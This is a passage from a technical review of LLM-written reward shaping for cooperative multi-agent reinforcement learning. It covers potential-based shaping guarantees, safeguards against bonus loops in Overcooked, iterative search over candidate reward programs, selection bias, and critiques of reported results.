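What a potential can change is the equilibrium that the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a small game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents get 10 if they then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Agents that learned independently with Q-learning played 100,000 episodes, and Devlin and Kudenko repeated each experiment 100 times:

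| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome, 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | The best outcome, 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours a mismatch | The safe outcome; the best outcome fell to 0% |
| Plain bonuses that favour a mismatch | The mismatch |

With the misleading potential, the agents never learned to mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. But the potential steered them into the poorer of the two sensible outcomes. They settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping. The plain bonuses were 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for the mismatch, so the agents received more reward for failing together than for succeeding. In this game the theorem ruled out the worst result, but a poor potential was still worse than no shaping.

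The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. A fixed potential has the same effect on Q-learning as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the agent's initial value estimates, a result that Devlin and Kudenko extend to teams. How much the potential helps therefore depends on those initial estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid an ideal potential, the true value of every state. When all its initial estimates were 1 or −1, the agent still hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. When they were 0, it converged quickly, though its performance took much longer to settle.

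They also point out that, with discounting and a positive potential, a step that raises the potential by less than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$ earns a negative reward. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and a cook's step towards the pot raises a distance-based potential from 90 to 90.5. The cook receives $0.99\times90.5-90\approx-0.4$. A step of the same length away from the pot would earn about −1.4, so the moves are still ranked correctly. But a learner whose estimates start at zero may at first prefer untried actions to a step in the right direction.

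Müller and Kudenko add the same constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This shifts the ordinary shaping rewards to suit the learner's initial estimates without changing which states the potential favours. The correction then falls on the final step, so they consider the method less suitable for short episodes.

### Potential left over at the end

The potentials cancel only if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

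In a team, potential left over at the end of an episode can create a new equilibrium. Grześ considers the same coordination game, ending as soon as the agents reach an outcome. If the mismatched outcome had a potential of 30 that was never cancelled, its payoff would rise from −10 to 20, and neither agent could gain by changing its action alone.

The rule also applies when an episode ends at a time limit, as every Overcooked episode does. The same arrangement of onions must therefore have its normal potential at step 150 but a potential of zero at the last step. If the repaired program did not set this final potential to zero, the first cook would keep the credit for onions that nobody used. The effect is small at $\gamma=0.99$, because a point at step 200 is worth about 0.13 points at the start, but it grows with the potential.

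Setting the final potential to zero has a drawback. It withdraws all the outstanding shaping reward in one step, and if the agents can't observe how much time remains, their critic can't predict when that step will come.

Large potentials can also discourage a learner from reaching the goal at first. Müller and Kudenko show that the final step into a goal looks attractive from the start only if the potential just before it is smaller than the reward for reaching the goal (with a small adjustment for the initial estimates). A similar limit applies to delivering a soup, which earns 20 points. The native shaping gives the second cook at least 14 points per soup, so turning those bonuses into a potential would leave about 6 points at delivery. If the potential were worth more than 20 points per soup, delivery would look like a loss until the learner corrected its estimates.

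### Potentials that change or depend on the past

Wu and colleagues don't claim the standard guarantee for their foraging potential, which depends on a cache of past events as well as the current state. They also change the weights and strength of the shaping at two checkpoints during training.

Neither feature breaks the guarantee by itself. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential vary with time:

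$$F=\gamma\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent reached the two states. The sum still telescopes, provided that the number subtracted at each step is exactly the number added at the step before. They tested this with potentials that carried no information at all, drawn at random between 0 and 50 each time an agent entered a state. A single agent in a maze learned more slowly but still found the shortest route, which takes 41 steps. In a version of the coordination game where the safe branch paid 5, agents without shaping learned the best outcome less than 10% of the time. Random potentials raised that share, apparently by changing what the agents tried, and never led them to the mismatch.

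The same reasoning applies when the potential depends on a cache. The cache's contents follow from what has happened so far in the episode, so the potential has a definite value that one step adds and the next subtracts. If the cache always starts empty, the amount left over doesn't depend on the agents' behaviour. Wu and colleagues' disclaimer is therefore more cautious about history than necessary.

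More importantly, their formula doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, and without that step the guarantee fails for any potential. Changing the weights between episodes is harmless, but if they change during an episode, the shaping reward would have to subtract the old state's potential as computed with the old weights. QMIX learns from stored episodes, so after a checkpoint its replay buffer could mix shaping rewards computed with the old and new weights. The proof covers a single sequence of experience and doesn't address this case.

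### Two departures in LCA

LCA rewards each agent for the change in its state's score, so the score acts as a potential, but Lin and colleagues leave out the discount factor. If the learner discounts, the sum no longer collapses to its two ends, and the leftover terms amount to

$$(1-\gamma)\big[\Phi(s_1)+\gamma\Phi(s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{N-2}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big].$$

The agent in effect receives a small reward for every step it spends in a high-scoring state. At $\gamma=0.99$, a state with a score of 10 gives about 0.1 per step, which could encourage the agent to linger just short of the goal. The agent can also gain a little reward from loops. Putting an onion down for 1 point and picking it up a step later for −1 gives a discounted total of $1-0.99=0.01$. Restoring the $\gamma$ would remove both effects.

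The other departure, the zero reward for an agent that stays still, is harder to fix. It prevents an idle agent from being rewarded for its teammate's progress, but it also prevents the agent from being penalised for setbacks while it is idle. In Pistonball, a piston could earn a reward for moving the ball forward, stay still without penalty while the ball rolled back, and then earn the reward again. Lin and colleagues report no such behaviour, and their best rewards led to the highest possible return, so the danger may be slight in tasks as short as theirs.

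Devlin, Yliniemi, Kudenko and Tumer (2014) incorporate information about individual contributions while preserving the Nash equilibria. They use the hypothetical score that a difference reward subtracts as the agent's potential, so no one has to design a potential for the task.

### Plain bonuses and their safeguards

Neither Urgun and Gungor nor Urgun requires a program to be potential-based. Both studies instead choose programs by task return, which would rule out a program whose trained team only passed onions. Those returns are evidence only about the teams they trained, so agents trained with a different seed or for longer could find a loophole. Researchers still need to examine what the trained agents do.

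Native shaping has no proof behind it either, but it is designed to prevent the obvious ways of collecting the same bonus over and over. A cook can't take an onion back out of a pot, so repeatedly earning the bonus for adding onions requires cooking the soup and clearing the pot. A cook can put down a dish and pick it up again, so the bonus for picking up a dish applies only when a dish is needed.

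Four common safeguards limit what a plain bonus can do, and a simple bound helps to compare them. Suppose all the agents receive the same rewards, and the bonuses are never negative and add at most $B$ points to an episode. The policy with the highest total reward then has a task return at most $B$ below the best possible, because bonuses can't make up for a larger loss. If $B$ is less than the 20 points earned for a soup, that policy loses less than one soup's worth of task return.

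**A small weight** lowers $B$ directly. Five soups earn more than passing an onion between the cooks if the weight is below 1.18, and more than the solo trick if it is below 0.54. But the bound describes the best policy, and for a team that has never delivered a soup, passing the onion still earns more than anything else it has learned to do. A small weight also weakens the program's guidance.

Clipping prevents a single faulty term from overwhelming the other rewards, but it doesn't stop the onion loop, in which agents collect an ordinary-sized bonus at every step. Clipping can also keep a potential's bonuses from cancelling out. If the limit were 1 in the repaired program, the drop of 3 at each delivery would shrink to 1, leaving 2 points uncancelled for every soup. A cap on the episode's total bonus would stop the loop, but it would also end the guidance once the agents reached the cap.

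**Fading** reduces the weight as training goes on, for example along a straight line from $\lambda_0$ to zero over $K$ steps:

$$\lambda_k=\lambda_0\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{k}{K}\Big).$$

With a starting weight of 2, passing stops being better than five soups after 41% of the schedule. Agents that keep training after the fade learn from the task reward alone, so the last phase of training pursues the real goal. But a team that has only ever passed onions gradually loses its only source of reward, and by then its policies may explore very little. If the fade comes too early, the guidance ends before the first delivery. The schedule is also one more setting to tune, and the critic has to keep up with changing rewards. Urgun's experiments used constant weights, so they don't show whether fading would have helped.

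**Once-only bonuses** stop agents from repeating a loop to collect the same reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts used the strictest version, rewarding only each agent's first crossing of each laser in an episode. In a kitchen, that rule would reward only the first of the 15 onions needed for five soups. A better rule tracks the largest number of onions that have crossed so far and gives a bonus only when that number rises. Passing one onion back and forth then earns each cook a single bonus, while five soups still earn 15. However, the reward now depends on a record the agents can't see. The cooks can also collect bonuses for onions they never cook, until they run out of counter space.

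| Method | Effect on the onion loop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small weight | Makes cooking worth more, once the team can cook | Weaker guidance |
| Clipping each step | None | Can stop a potential from cancelling |
| Fading | Removes the profit late in training | A schedule to tune; guidance may end too soon |
| Once-only bonuses | Leaves one bonus per cook | Hidden memory |
| Potential | Removes the profit entirely | Can't make a risky joint action worthwhile |

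These methods combine well. A program can use a potential for handoffs, because the cooks can undo them, and a plain bonus for putting an onion in a pot, because the cooks can't take it back out. If a potential's weight shrinks over time, each step has to subtract the previous state's potential at the old weight, as Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials requires.

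## Generating, testing and choosing between candidate programs

A reward program can pass every validity check, or be a proper potential that leaves the goal unchanged, and still fail to help a team learn. Researchers therefore have the language model write several programs, train a team with each and compare the results. Each comparison takes at least one training run, so a search needs a good way to decide what to try next and to distinguish a good program from a lucky run.

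### The common loop

The search looks for the program whose trained team has the highest expected task return:

$$p^\star=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\text{Train}(p))\big].$$

$\text{Train}(p)$ is the joint policy that the learner produces with program $p$. The expectation covers the randomness in training, such as the networks' starting weights and the actions that agents happen to try. Nobody can calculate this value from the code, so a search has to estimate it by trial:

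1. The language model reads the task material and any earlier results, and writes one or more candidates.
2. The system runs its validity checks, then repairs or rejects the programs that fail.
3. The learner trains a new team with each remaining candidate, using the same settings every time.
4. The trained teams play without shaping rewards, and the system measures their task return.
5. The language model receives the scores and other evidence, and the next generation begins.

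BIRD, a benchmark from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), implements 14 published methods as different settings of one such loop. One setting controls how a fixed number of candidates is divided among generations. With 16 candidates from Eureka, the number of generations made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results, so feedback helped where the first attempts had not already solved the task. With 80 candidates, shrinking or growing the generations over the run changed the results very little.

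Screening candidate programs before training can reduce the number of training runs. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) designs rewards for a robot that moves through a crowd. It starts with stored recordings of good and bad trips, which simple rules rank by success, then progress, then collisions. A candidate scores highly if its rewards put the recordings in a similar order. The language model uses these scores to improve the candidates before any training. *EvoNav* then trains small policies briefly, and finally does a few full training runs.

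A stuck team may have no successful recordings for candidate programs to rank, although people could script some. Screening candidates by how they rank recordings may also reject very few. During BIRD's development, a check that each candidate rewarded an expert's behaviour more than random behaviour rejected none of about 600 candidates.

Training every team from scratch takes longer than continuing from the best policy so far, but it keeps the comparison fair. A team that starts from an existing policy has already learned from earlier rewards, so its score is a weaker measure of the new program.

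A search also needs a rule for what to keep. *R²E* (2026) notes that most iterative systems build only on the best program from the previous generation, so one bad generation can lose a good idea. It therefore keeps a pool of the best programs found so far across generations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, store individual reward terms instead of whole programs. They discard new versions that score more than a set margin below the best result so far, and return to the previous pool if none is good enough. Both systems design rewards for single agents.

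### Two generations of four programs

Urgun and Gungor run a separate search for each kitchen, starting each with an empty archive. In the first generation, the language model writes four programs from the task description, the list of logged signals and the interface. MAPPO trains a new team for 21 iterations with each valid program.

The system then measures each team's task return and calculates the three diagnostics: payoff imbalance, incentive alignment and action coupling. It stores these results with the program in the archive. The language model receives summaries of the archive and writes four more programs, which go through the same test. At the end, the system selects the program with the highest task return in the whole archive, which may be one from the first generation.

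The diagnostics only guide what the model writes next. For example, a high payoff imbalance in Forced Coordination could lead the model to add a reward for the cook who supplies the onions. If the new program balances the rewards but its team delivers fewer soups, it still ranks lower.

The best second-generation program scored higher than the best first-generation program in all four kitchens. If the feedback had made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 16. That is encouraging, but Urgun and Gungor don't compare their search with one that leaves out the diagnostics, so the model might have improved its programs just as much from the scores alone.

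A test of 21 iterations also favours programs that produce results early. Suppose a team trained with one program delivers a few soups early on, while a team trained with another is still learning handoffs that would lead to more soups later. The first program would be chosen after the short test. Training the two or three best programs for longer before the final choice would reduce this risk.

### Testing a change against no change

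Urgun and Gungor keep a program fixed while a team trains with it. Wu and colleagues' system, LLM-ALSO, adjusts the shaping reward during training, because a team that can't find food needs different help from one that finds it but can't collect it together. One language model, the Critic, reads the task returns and a summary of the agents' behaviour, and writes a diagnosis with supporting evidence, limits on what to try and possible risks. A second, the Generator, turns the diagnosis into new weights, a mode and a strength for the six fixed reward components.

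After the diagnostic run, the Generator proposes three configurations, and the system trains a team with each for 850,000 steps. The Critic reviews the results, and the Generator proposes three more. The system then picks one configuration and continues training its existing team from around 800,000 steps.

In the shorter of the two training schedules, which lasts 2.05 million steps, the system pauses at 1 million and 1.5 million steps to test possible changes to the shaping. It makes copies of the current team and trains each for another 300,000 steps. One copy keeps the current shaping as a control. Three others try new configurations, typically a direct response to the diagnosis, a different approach and a cautious adjustment. Using these results, the models propose three more configurations, for a total of seven branches at each checkpoint.

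A fixed formula scores each branch $b$ by its task returns during the short run:

$$\begin{aligned}S(b)={}&0.35\,\text{LastK}+0.35\,\text{AUC}+0.20\,\text{Final}+0.10\,\text{Best}\\&-0.10\,(\text{SpikeGap}+\text{StdLastK}).\end{aligned}$$

LastK is the average of the last few evaluations, and StdLastK is their standard deviation. AUC summarises the return over the whole branch, Final is the last evaluation and Best is the highest. SpikeGap is Best minus LastK, so it is large when a branch did well only briefly.

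Because SpikeGap contains Best with a minus sign, the two Best terms cancel, and the formula simplifies to

$$S(b)=0.45\,\text{LastK}+0.35\,\text{AUC}+0.20\,\text{Final}-0.10\,\text{StdLastK}.$$

A brief peak therefore affects the score only through AUC. For example, a branch might reach 0.8 once but have a LastK, AUC and Final of 0.3 each and a StdLastK of 0.05. Its score is $0.30-0.005=0.295$, lower than the 0.40 of a branch that stays at 0.4 throughout.

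The margin is a branch's score minus the control's. Wu and colleagues give the scores for one QMIX run on a 10-by-10 foraging map with two agents and one food item. The updates at the two checkpoints are different configurations:

| Branch | Score at 1 million steps | Margin | Score at 1.5 million steps | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.216 | 0 | 0.765 | 0 |
| Update 1 | 0.275 | 0.058 | 0.627 | −0.138 |
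| Update 2 | 0.383 | **0.167** | 0.756 | −0.009 |
| Update 3 | 0.254 | 0.038 | 0.767 | **0.002** |

At 1 million steps, the system accepted the update with the margin of 0.167 and continued training from the end of that branch. At 1.5 million steps, the best margin was 0.002, which the system treated as a tie, so it kept the current shaping. The three second-round updates at that checkpoint did worse than the control by 0.079 to 0.195.

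A fixed rule makes the decision, so neither language model can approve its own proposal. The rule also accounts for stability and rejects near ties, but Wu and colleagues give no numerical threshold for these. They acknowledge that short branches can't perfectly predict how training will go later.

The control matters because a team may improve during those 300,000 steps whatever the shaping. Without it, a system might attribute progress to a new configuration when the old one would have produced the same progress. But comparing the best of six updates with a single control favors the updates. Even if all six were exactly as good as no change, the best of them would beat the control by about 1.27 standard deviations of a branch's score, on average.

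When the system selects an update, it keeps that branch's trained policies as well as its shaping configuration. Seven branches with identical shaping would still produce slightly different teams, and continuing from the best one could help by itself. A comparison with seven no-change branches would separate this effect from the benefit of better shaping, but Wu and colleagues don't report one.

On the same map, a version with a single language model, using the same branches and acceptance rule, reached a best task return of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the two-model version. A single model that chose one configuration and kept it throughout reached only 0.83. Most of the gain in peak return therefore came from adapting the shaping and selecting branches, though these results don't show which of the two mattered more. Separating the roles made a clearer difference to the average return over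 training, which was 0.32 with two models and 0.26 with one.

### A model that chooses its own evidence

Both of these systems fix in advance which statistics the language model will see. GARDEN, by Urgun, lets the model choose what to examine. The model, GPT-6.1 Sol, works in a restricted command shell where it can read the source code of the environment and the learner. It can also open recorded movements, learning curves, losses and saved policies, and write its own programs to analyse them. The model discovered the unused pot in the Bottleneck kitchen this way.

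The search has three generations of two candidates each. Each candidate comes from a separate session, in which the model has access to all the programs, reports and results from earlier generations but not to the other session's current work. Keeping the sessions separate makes it less likely that both will follow the same idea.

During a session, the model can request up to two trial training runs of a draft on a development scenario of its choice. Each trial uses the same learner, seed and number of steps (about five million) as the formal test. The model can then revise the draft, and one such revision produced the large improvement in the five-marine battle. At the end, the model submits a program and a short report on the evidence, the idea behind the design and its limitations.

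The system then tests the program on all three development scenarios. In Overcooked, these are Cramped Room, Bottleneck and Coordination Ring. If a program's teams earn a task return of $x$ in one scenario and teams trained with native shaping earn $y$, the program's improvement there is

$$g=\frac{x-y}{\max(1,\,|y|)}.$$

The selection score is the average of $g$ over the three scenarios, and the program with the highest score wins.

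The division turns differences in return into relative improvements, so a kitchen where teams deliver many soups doesn't count for more than one where they deliver few. Suppose native shaping gives returns of 200, 180 and 100, and two programs give these results:

| Program | Returns | Relative improvements | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220, 198, 150 | 10%, 10%, 50% | 0.233 |
| B | 260, 234, 100 | 30%, 30%, 0% | 0.200 |

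The rule chooses program A, although B adds more points in total. Win rates can't exceed 1, so for them the denominator is always 1 and the rule compares absolute differences.

The rule can give one scenario too much weight when native shaping almost never succeeds there. If native shaping had a return of 1 point in one kitchen, a program that raised this to 41 would have a relative improvement of 40 (4,000%) there, which no realistic loss in the other two kitchens could outweigh. Capping the improvement from any one scenario would prevent this, but the cap would be another setting to choose.

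Urgun then used the winning program unchanged in the unseen scenarios. For comparison, Urgun also ran two more limited searches in SMAX, with the same number of candidates and trial training runs. In one, the model received fixed reports on training. In the other, it refined the previous generation's best program using Eureka-style feedback. The model had no shell in either search and could not write its own analyses.

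The program from the full search beat both in the unseen battles, by an average of 5.7 and 10.7 percentage points. However, the full search made 155 calls to the language model, compared with 18 for each of the others, and Urgun ran each search only once. The result supports combining more evidence with more effort, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

### How much evidence a search discards

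Single-agent research gives a reason to let the model look back through all earlier candidates. *Beyond Scripted Search*, published by Li and colleagues in September 2026, examined a search that arranged candidates in a tree and used their scores to decide which to develop further. On a task in which two robot hands close a door, the search never reused 79% of its 128 candidates, so their code, training curves and error messages appeared in no later prompt. Over seven manipulation tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best score so far nor appeared in a later prompt.

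Each of those candidates had required a training run, which took from 23 minutes to more than two hours on average, depending on the task. A failed program can be informative. If the learning curve for one reward term rises while the success rate stays at zero, agents may be collecting that reward without doing the task. A search that carries forward only its best program loses this information.

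ARBO, the system that Li and colleagues built in response, keeps every candidate with its score, the learning curve of each reward term and any error trace. The language model can search these records but can't change them. It keeps its own notes on what went wrong and what to try next in a separate file.

The search follows a fixed schedule. It explores new designs for the first five rounds, then tries to improve the best one. After 20 rounds in a row without improvement, it explores again for up to five rounds. This stops the model from making small changes to the same program indefinitely.

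With 128 candidates per task, ARBO's best programs had an average success rate of 91.8% on ten two-handed manipulation tasks, compared with 79.2% for Eureka, the strongest of the five alternatives. On every task that Li and colleagues used for this comparison, removing the stored results hurt performance more than removing the model's notes. Letting a retrieval program choose which records the model saw usually did less harm than removing the records, but it still limited the gains.

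One of Li and colleagues' four domains, traffic control in simulated road networks, has several learners. Each set of traffic lights learns independently, using its own part of the generated reward. All the search methods finished at nearly the same level, with ARBO slightly below the average of the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the frequent feedback in traffic control, where delays can be measured at every step. A cooperative task with sparse rewards might benefit more from the full history, as their sparse power-grid task did, but they did not test one.

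### Which design choices help

Researchers have added many features to these searches, usually with a test on only a few tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which appeared in October 2026, switched 30 of them on one at a time in up to three existing systems. It used nine simulated robot tasks and five random seeds for each combination. Most showed no clear benefit, including several that its authors had proposed themselves. Four did help:

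| Design choice | What it does |
|---|---|
| Peak checkpoint | Evaluates the saved policy that earned the most from the candidate's own reward, not the last policy |
| Summarised feedback | Gives the model a summary of the results instead of the full details |
| Task success as the score | Ranks candidates by whether their policies complete the task |
| Four-turn history | Includes the last four turns of the conversation when the model writes the next program |

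If "clear benefit" means that a 95% confidence interval lies above zero, 30 useless features would produce an average of about 0.75 clear benefits by chance. The four observed are well above that, though their measured effects are probably somewhat too large because they were the best of 30 results.

Nobody has tested whether the four choices help teams. All nine tasks have one robot and one stream of reward, and the benchmark covers only robot control. For a team, "the policy that earned the most from its own reward" is ambiguous when each agent has a different reward. Adding the rewards could favour a policy with which one cook earned a lot and the other did nothing. With the original two-cook program, the highest-earning policy could also be the one that was best at passing one onion back and forth.

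Summaries carry a similar risk, since a team average can hide an idle agent. The four-turn history would make little difference in a search as short as Urgun and Gungor's, where the archive summaries already cover all earlier candidates. Ranking by task success is the easiest of the four to carry over, and all three team systems already rank by task return.

The benchmark also measured how far the generated rewards were from the hand-written ones, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, this distance fell significantly over five rounds in one case and rose in ten. It had almost no correlation with how well the trained robots did. Resemblance to the hand-written reward is therefore a poor reason to choose a program.

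### When every candidate scores zero

Task return is the right measure of success, but it can't rank programs whose teams never succeed. Suppose one program teaches cooks to fill the pots and another teaches them nothing. If neither team delivers a soup during a short test, both programs score zero, and the search may discard the first even though it was close to working.

GARDEN's tie-breaking rules don't help when every team scores zero in every scenario. They compare the improvement in the worst scenario, then the average task return, and finally an arbitrary identifier. The first two comparisons also tie in this case, so the choice depends on the identifier. LLM-ALSO has the same difficulty because every term in its branch score comes from the task return.

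Scores just above zero are hardly a better basis for choosing between programs. Suppose two programs are equally good, and the team trained with each one delivers a soup in 1% of episodes. In a test of 64 episodes, each team has a probability of $1-0.99^{64}\approx0.47$ of delivering at least once. There is about a 50% chance that exactly one of the two teams delivers, in which case the rule picks that team's program even though the difference is due to chance.

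When task returns tie, shaping rewards are a poor way to choose between programs because each program sets its own scale. Multiplying all its bonuses by ten would multiply a program's score by ten without improving its team. A better tie-breaker is a list of milestones that people write before the search and apply to every candidate. In the divided kitchen, these could be onions that cross the counter, full pots, and dishes that reach the second cook. If the milestone counts are used only to break ties, they can never outweigh a delivery.

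Milestones can still mislead if a team gets credit each time it passes the same onion back and forth, so the count should record how many different onions reach a pot. If ties are common, it may be better to train for longer or start the search in an easier kitchen where some teams succeed.

### The best score is usually too high

Training twice with the same reward program produces two different teams. A score from one run is therefore the program's average return plus random variation, and choosing the highest score favours programs whose run happened to score well.

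Suppose that a search tests eight equally good programs. Each gives an average return of 100, and scores from single runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. The expected value of the highest score is

$$100+1.42\times20\approx128.$$

The winner appears 28% better than the average program, although all eight are the same. The bias grows with the number of candidates, from about 1.0 standard deviation for four to 1.4 for eight and 2.6 for 128. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of the same problem in randomised experiments, credits Smith and Winkler with naming it the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

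Real programs differ in quality, so the highest-scoring program is usually better than average, but by less than the difference in scores. If the programs' true averages also have a standard deviation of 20, the highest of eight scores is expected to be about 140. The program with that score has an expected true average of only about 120, so half of its apparent lead is due to luck.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes two automatic searches for intrinsic rewards. One used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates on promising areas, and the other tried candidates at random. Both searches scored each candidate on three training seeds per task. The top three candidates from each search were then tested on ten new seeds per task.

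In new runs with new seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower, by 0.096 to 0.179, and all three random-search finalists scored higher, by 0.022 to 0.108. The best CMA-ES score fell from 0.707 to 0.596, below the best random-search score, which rose from 0.610 to 0.632. Selection bias could explain the fall in the CMA-ES scores but not the rise in the random-search scores. The paper treats the bias as a tentative explanation, since the two searches also used different sets of new seeds.

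The remedy is to train new teams with the winning program, using seeds that were not used in the search, and to report only those results. The baseline needs the same number of new runs. If the search produces several close finalists, new runs can help to choose between them, but the winner's score from those runs is again slightly too high, so the reported result needs another set of seeds.

Running more evaluation episodes measures one trained team more accurately, but it can't show how well the program would work for another. Urgun and Gungor report ± figures for variation between episodes, not between training runs, and don't report retraining their selected programs on new seeds. Their reported returns may therefore be too high, though the size of the bias can't be calculated without knowing how much returns vary between runs.

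A reward program's score depends partly on luck in training and in the evaluation episodes, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the search. If the aim is one good team, a lucky training run is a real advantage because researchers can keep the trained policies, and only the luck in evaluation does not carry over. If the aim is a program for training new teams, neither kind of luck carries over.

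Training each candidate with one seed can still be a sensible way to search. With a budget of eight training runs, a researcher could test eight programs once or four programs twice. If programs and seeds cause equal variation, the winner's true average is expected to be about 1.0 standard deviation above a typical program's when testing eight, compared with 0.84 when testing four. Even if seeds cause three times as much variation as programs, the two plans are almost equal, at 0.45 and 0.44. These figures assume that scores are normally distributed and that the model can write eight programs as varied as the first four.

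Li and colleagues search with a single seed and then retrain their best programs with five new ones, although their main comparison of manipulation tasks reports the best scores from the search itself. Urgun also searches with a single seed, then uses new seeds to train ten teams for each reward in each unseen scenario. Those ten runs show how reliably a program trains teams, but they can't show how good a program would result from repeating the search, because Urgun developed each program only once.

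## Measured gains and the cost of the search

Nearly every study of teams reports a gain from its generated rewards, but the baselines differ. Some studies use the task reward alone, which almost any sensible shaping might beat. Others use shaping written by people, which is a harder test. Finding a good program also takes many training runs, which the finished program's learning curve doesn't include. LERO and LCA add little to this comparison, since LERO's gains came mostly from generated observations and LCA's scores include hand-written rewards.

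### Four kitchens with a search for each

Urgun and Gungor compare a baseline with the best program from each generation of their search. The table gives task returns, with the spread across evaluation episodes:

| Kitchen | Baseline | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Deliveries, baseline | Deliveries, generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 ± 39 | 180 ± 25 | 188 ± 10 | 7.40 | 9.40 |
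| Forced Coordination | 32 ± 14 | 55 ± 26 | 103 ± 29 | 1.60 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 ± 5 | 102 ± 28 | 153 ± 24 | 0.15 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 ± 38 | 322 ± 36 | 381 ± 25 | 11.55 | 19.05 |

The largest relative gains are in the two kitchens where the baseline did worst. The return more than tripled in Forced Coordination, where every soup needs handoffs, but rose by only 27% in Cramped Room.

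Coordination Ring has the most striking result but the least reliable baseline figure. Urgun and Gungor describe a nearly 12-fold increase in deliveries, from 0.15 to 7.65, but those two numbers differ by a factor of 51. The returns, 13 and 153, differ by a factor of about 12. The baseline figures are also inconsistent with each other, because 0.15 deliveries at 20 points each would give a return of 3, not 13. In the other eleven pairs of return and delivery figures, including the first-generation ones, the return is exactly 20 times the number of deliveries. A baseline of 0.65 deliveries would fit both the return and the 12-fold increase, so 0.15 may be a misprint.

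The spread of ±5 can't be right either. If every episode's return is a multiple of 20 and the average is 13, the standard deviation is at least 9.5. The main result still holds despite these errors, since the baseline team delivered less than one soup per episode and the second-generation team more than seven. But the ratio between the two is not very informative, because the baseline is so close to zero.

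Some of the other scores look too high for the stated episode length of 200 steps. A soup takes 20 steps to cook in the original benchmark by Carroll and colleagues, and *CooT* (2025) gives the same figure in its instructions for human players. With two cooks, one of them has to put in at least two of the three onions. After the first, that cook needs four more steps to turn away, take another, turn back and put it in. A pot therefore needs at least 24 steps per soup and can produce at most eight soups in 200 steps.

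The second-generation team averaged 9.40 deliveries in the standard Cramped Room, which has only one pot, and 19.05 in Asymmetric Advantages, where two pots limit deliveries to 16. Either the episodes were longer than stated or the rules differed from the original. The scores would be possible in the 400-step episodes that Carroll and colleagues used. The comparison within each kitchen still holds if every team played under the same conditions, but the returns shouldn't be compared with those of other studies.

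The baseline is also unclear. Urgun and Gungor call it the benchmark's "default sparse reward function" in one place and the "default environment-defined reward baseline" in another. They also write that the environment gives no intermediate rewards, so the baseline teams probably trained on the task reward alone. If so, the study shows that generated shaping beats no shaping, but not that it beats an environment's built-in shaping.

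The ± figures don't cover variation between training runs, so the small gain in Cramped Room could come from one lucky run. The gains in Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring would be harder to explain that way, but only more runs could show whether luck explains them.

### Foraging gains depend on the map and the learner

In their tests of LLM-ALSO, Wu and colleagues include a useful control that Urgun and Gungor lack. It uses the same six reward components as LLM-ALSO, but with a fixed configuration selected from three that people had written beforehand. The table shows the average task return over training:

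| Map, agents and food items | QMIX: task reward | QMIX: fixed shaping | QMIX: LLM-ALSO | MAPPO: task reward | MAPPO: fixed shaping | MAPPO: LLM-ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, 2 agents, 1 item | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8×8, 2 agents, 2 items | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 8×8, 2 agents, 2 items, short sight | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
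| 10×10, 2 agents, 1 item | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 15×15, 3 agents, 4 items | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

MAPPO gained most clearly on the largest map, where its average rose from 0.42 to 0.72 and its peak also rose. Its average didn't change on the second map in the table. QMIX still almost failed on the largest map, with a peak of only 0.10.

On the largest map, fixed shaping with hand-written settings raised MAPPO's average to 0.55, which accounts for 0.13 of the total gain of 0.30. A configuration that a language model chose once and that then stayed fixed gave 0.58, only slightly higher. The full procedure, with diagnosis, short test branches and changes during training, added the remaining 0.14.

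Average returns may overstate LLM-ALSO's performance because of how Wu and colleagues construct its learning curve. The reported trajectory starts from the end of the chosen pilot run, at about 800,000 steps. If the average starts there too, it leaves out the period when returns are lowest. For example, a team whose return rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 2.05 million steps averages 0.50 over the whole run, but 0.70 without the first 800,000 steps. Even if the average includes the early period, that period comes from a pilot run chosen out of six. Peak returns are the safer comparison because they don't depend on whether the early steps are counted.

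Wu and colleagues give standard deviations over random seeds but not the number of seeds. On the largest map, MAPPO's average had a standard deviation of 0.10 with the task reward and 0.04 with LLM-ALSO, both small compared with the difference of 0.30 between the two averages. Most of the gains on the easier maps are within one or two standard deviations.

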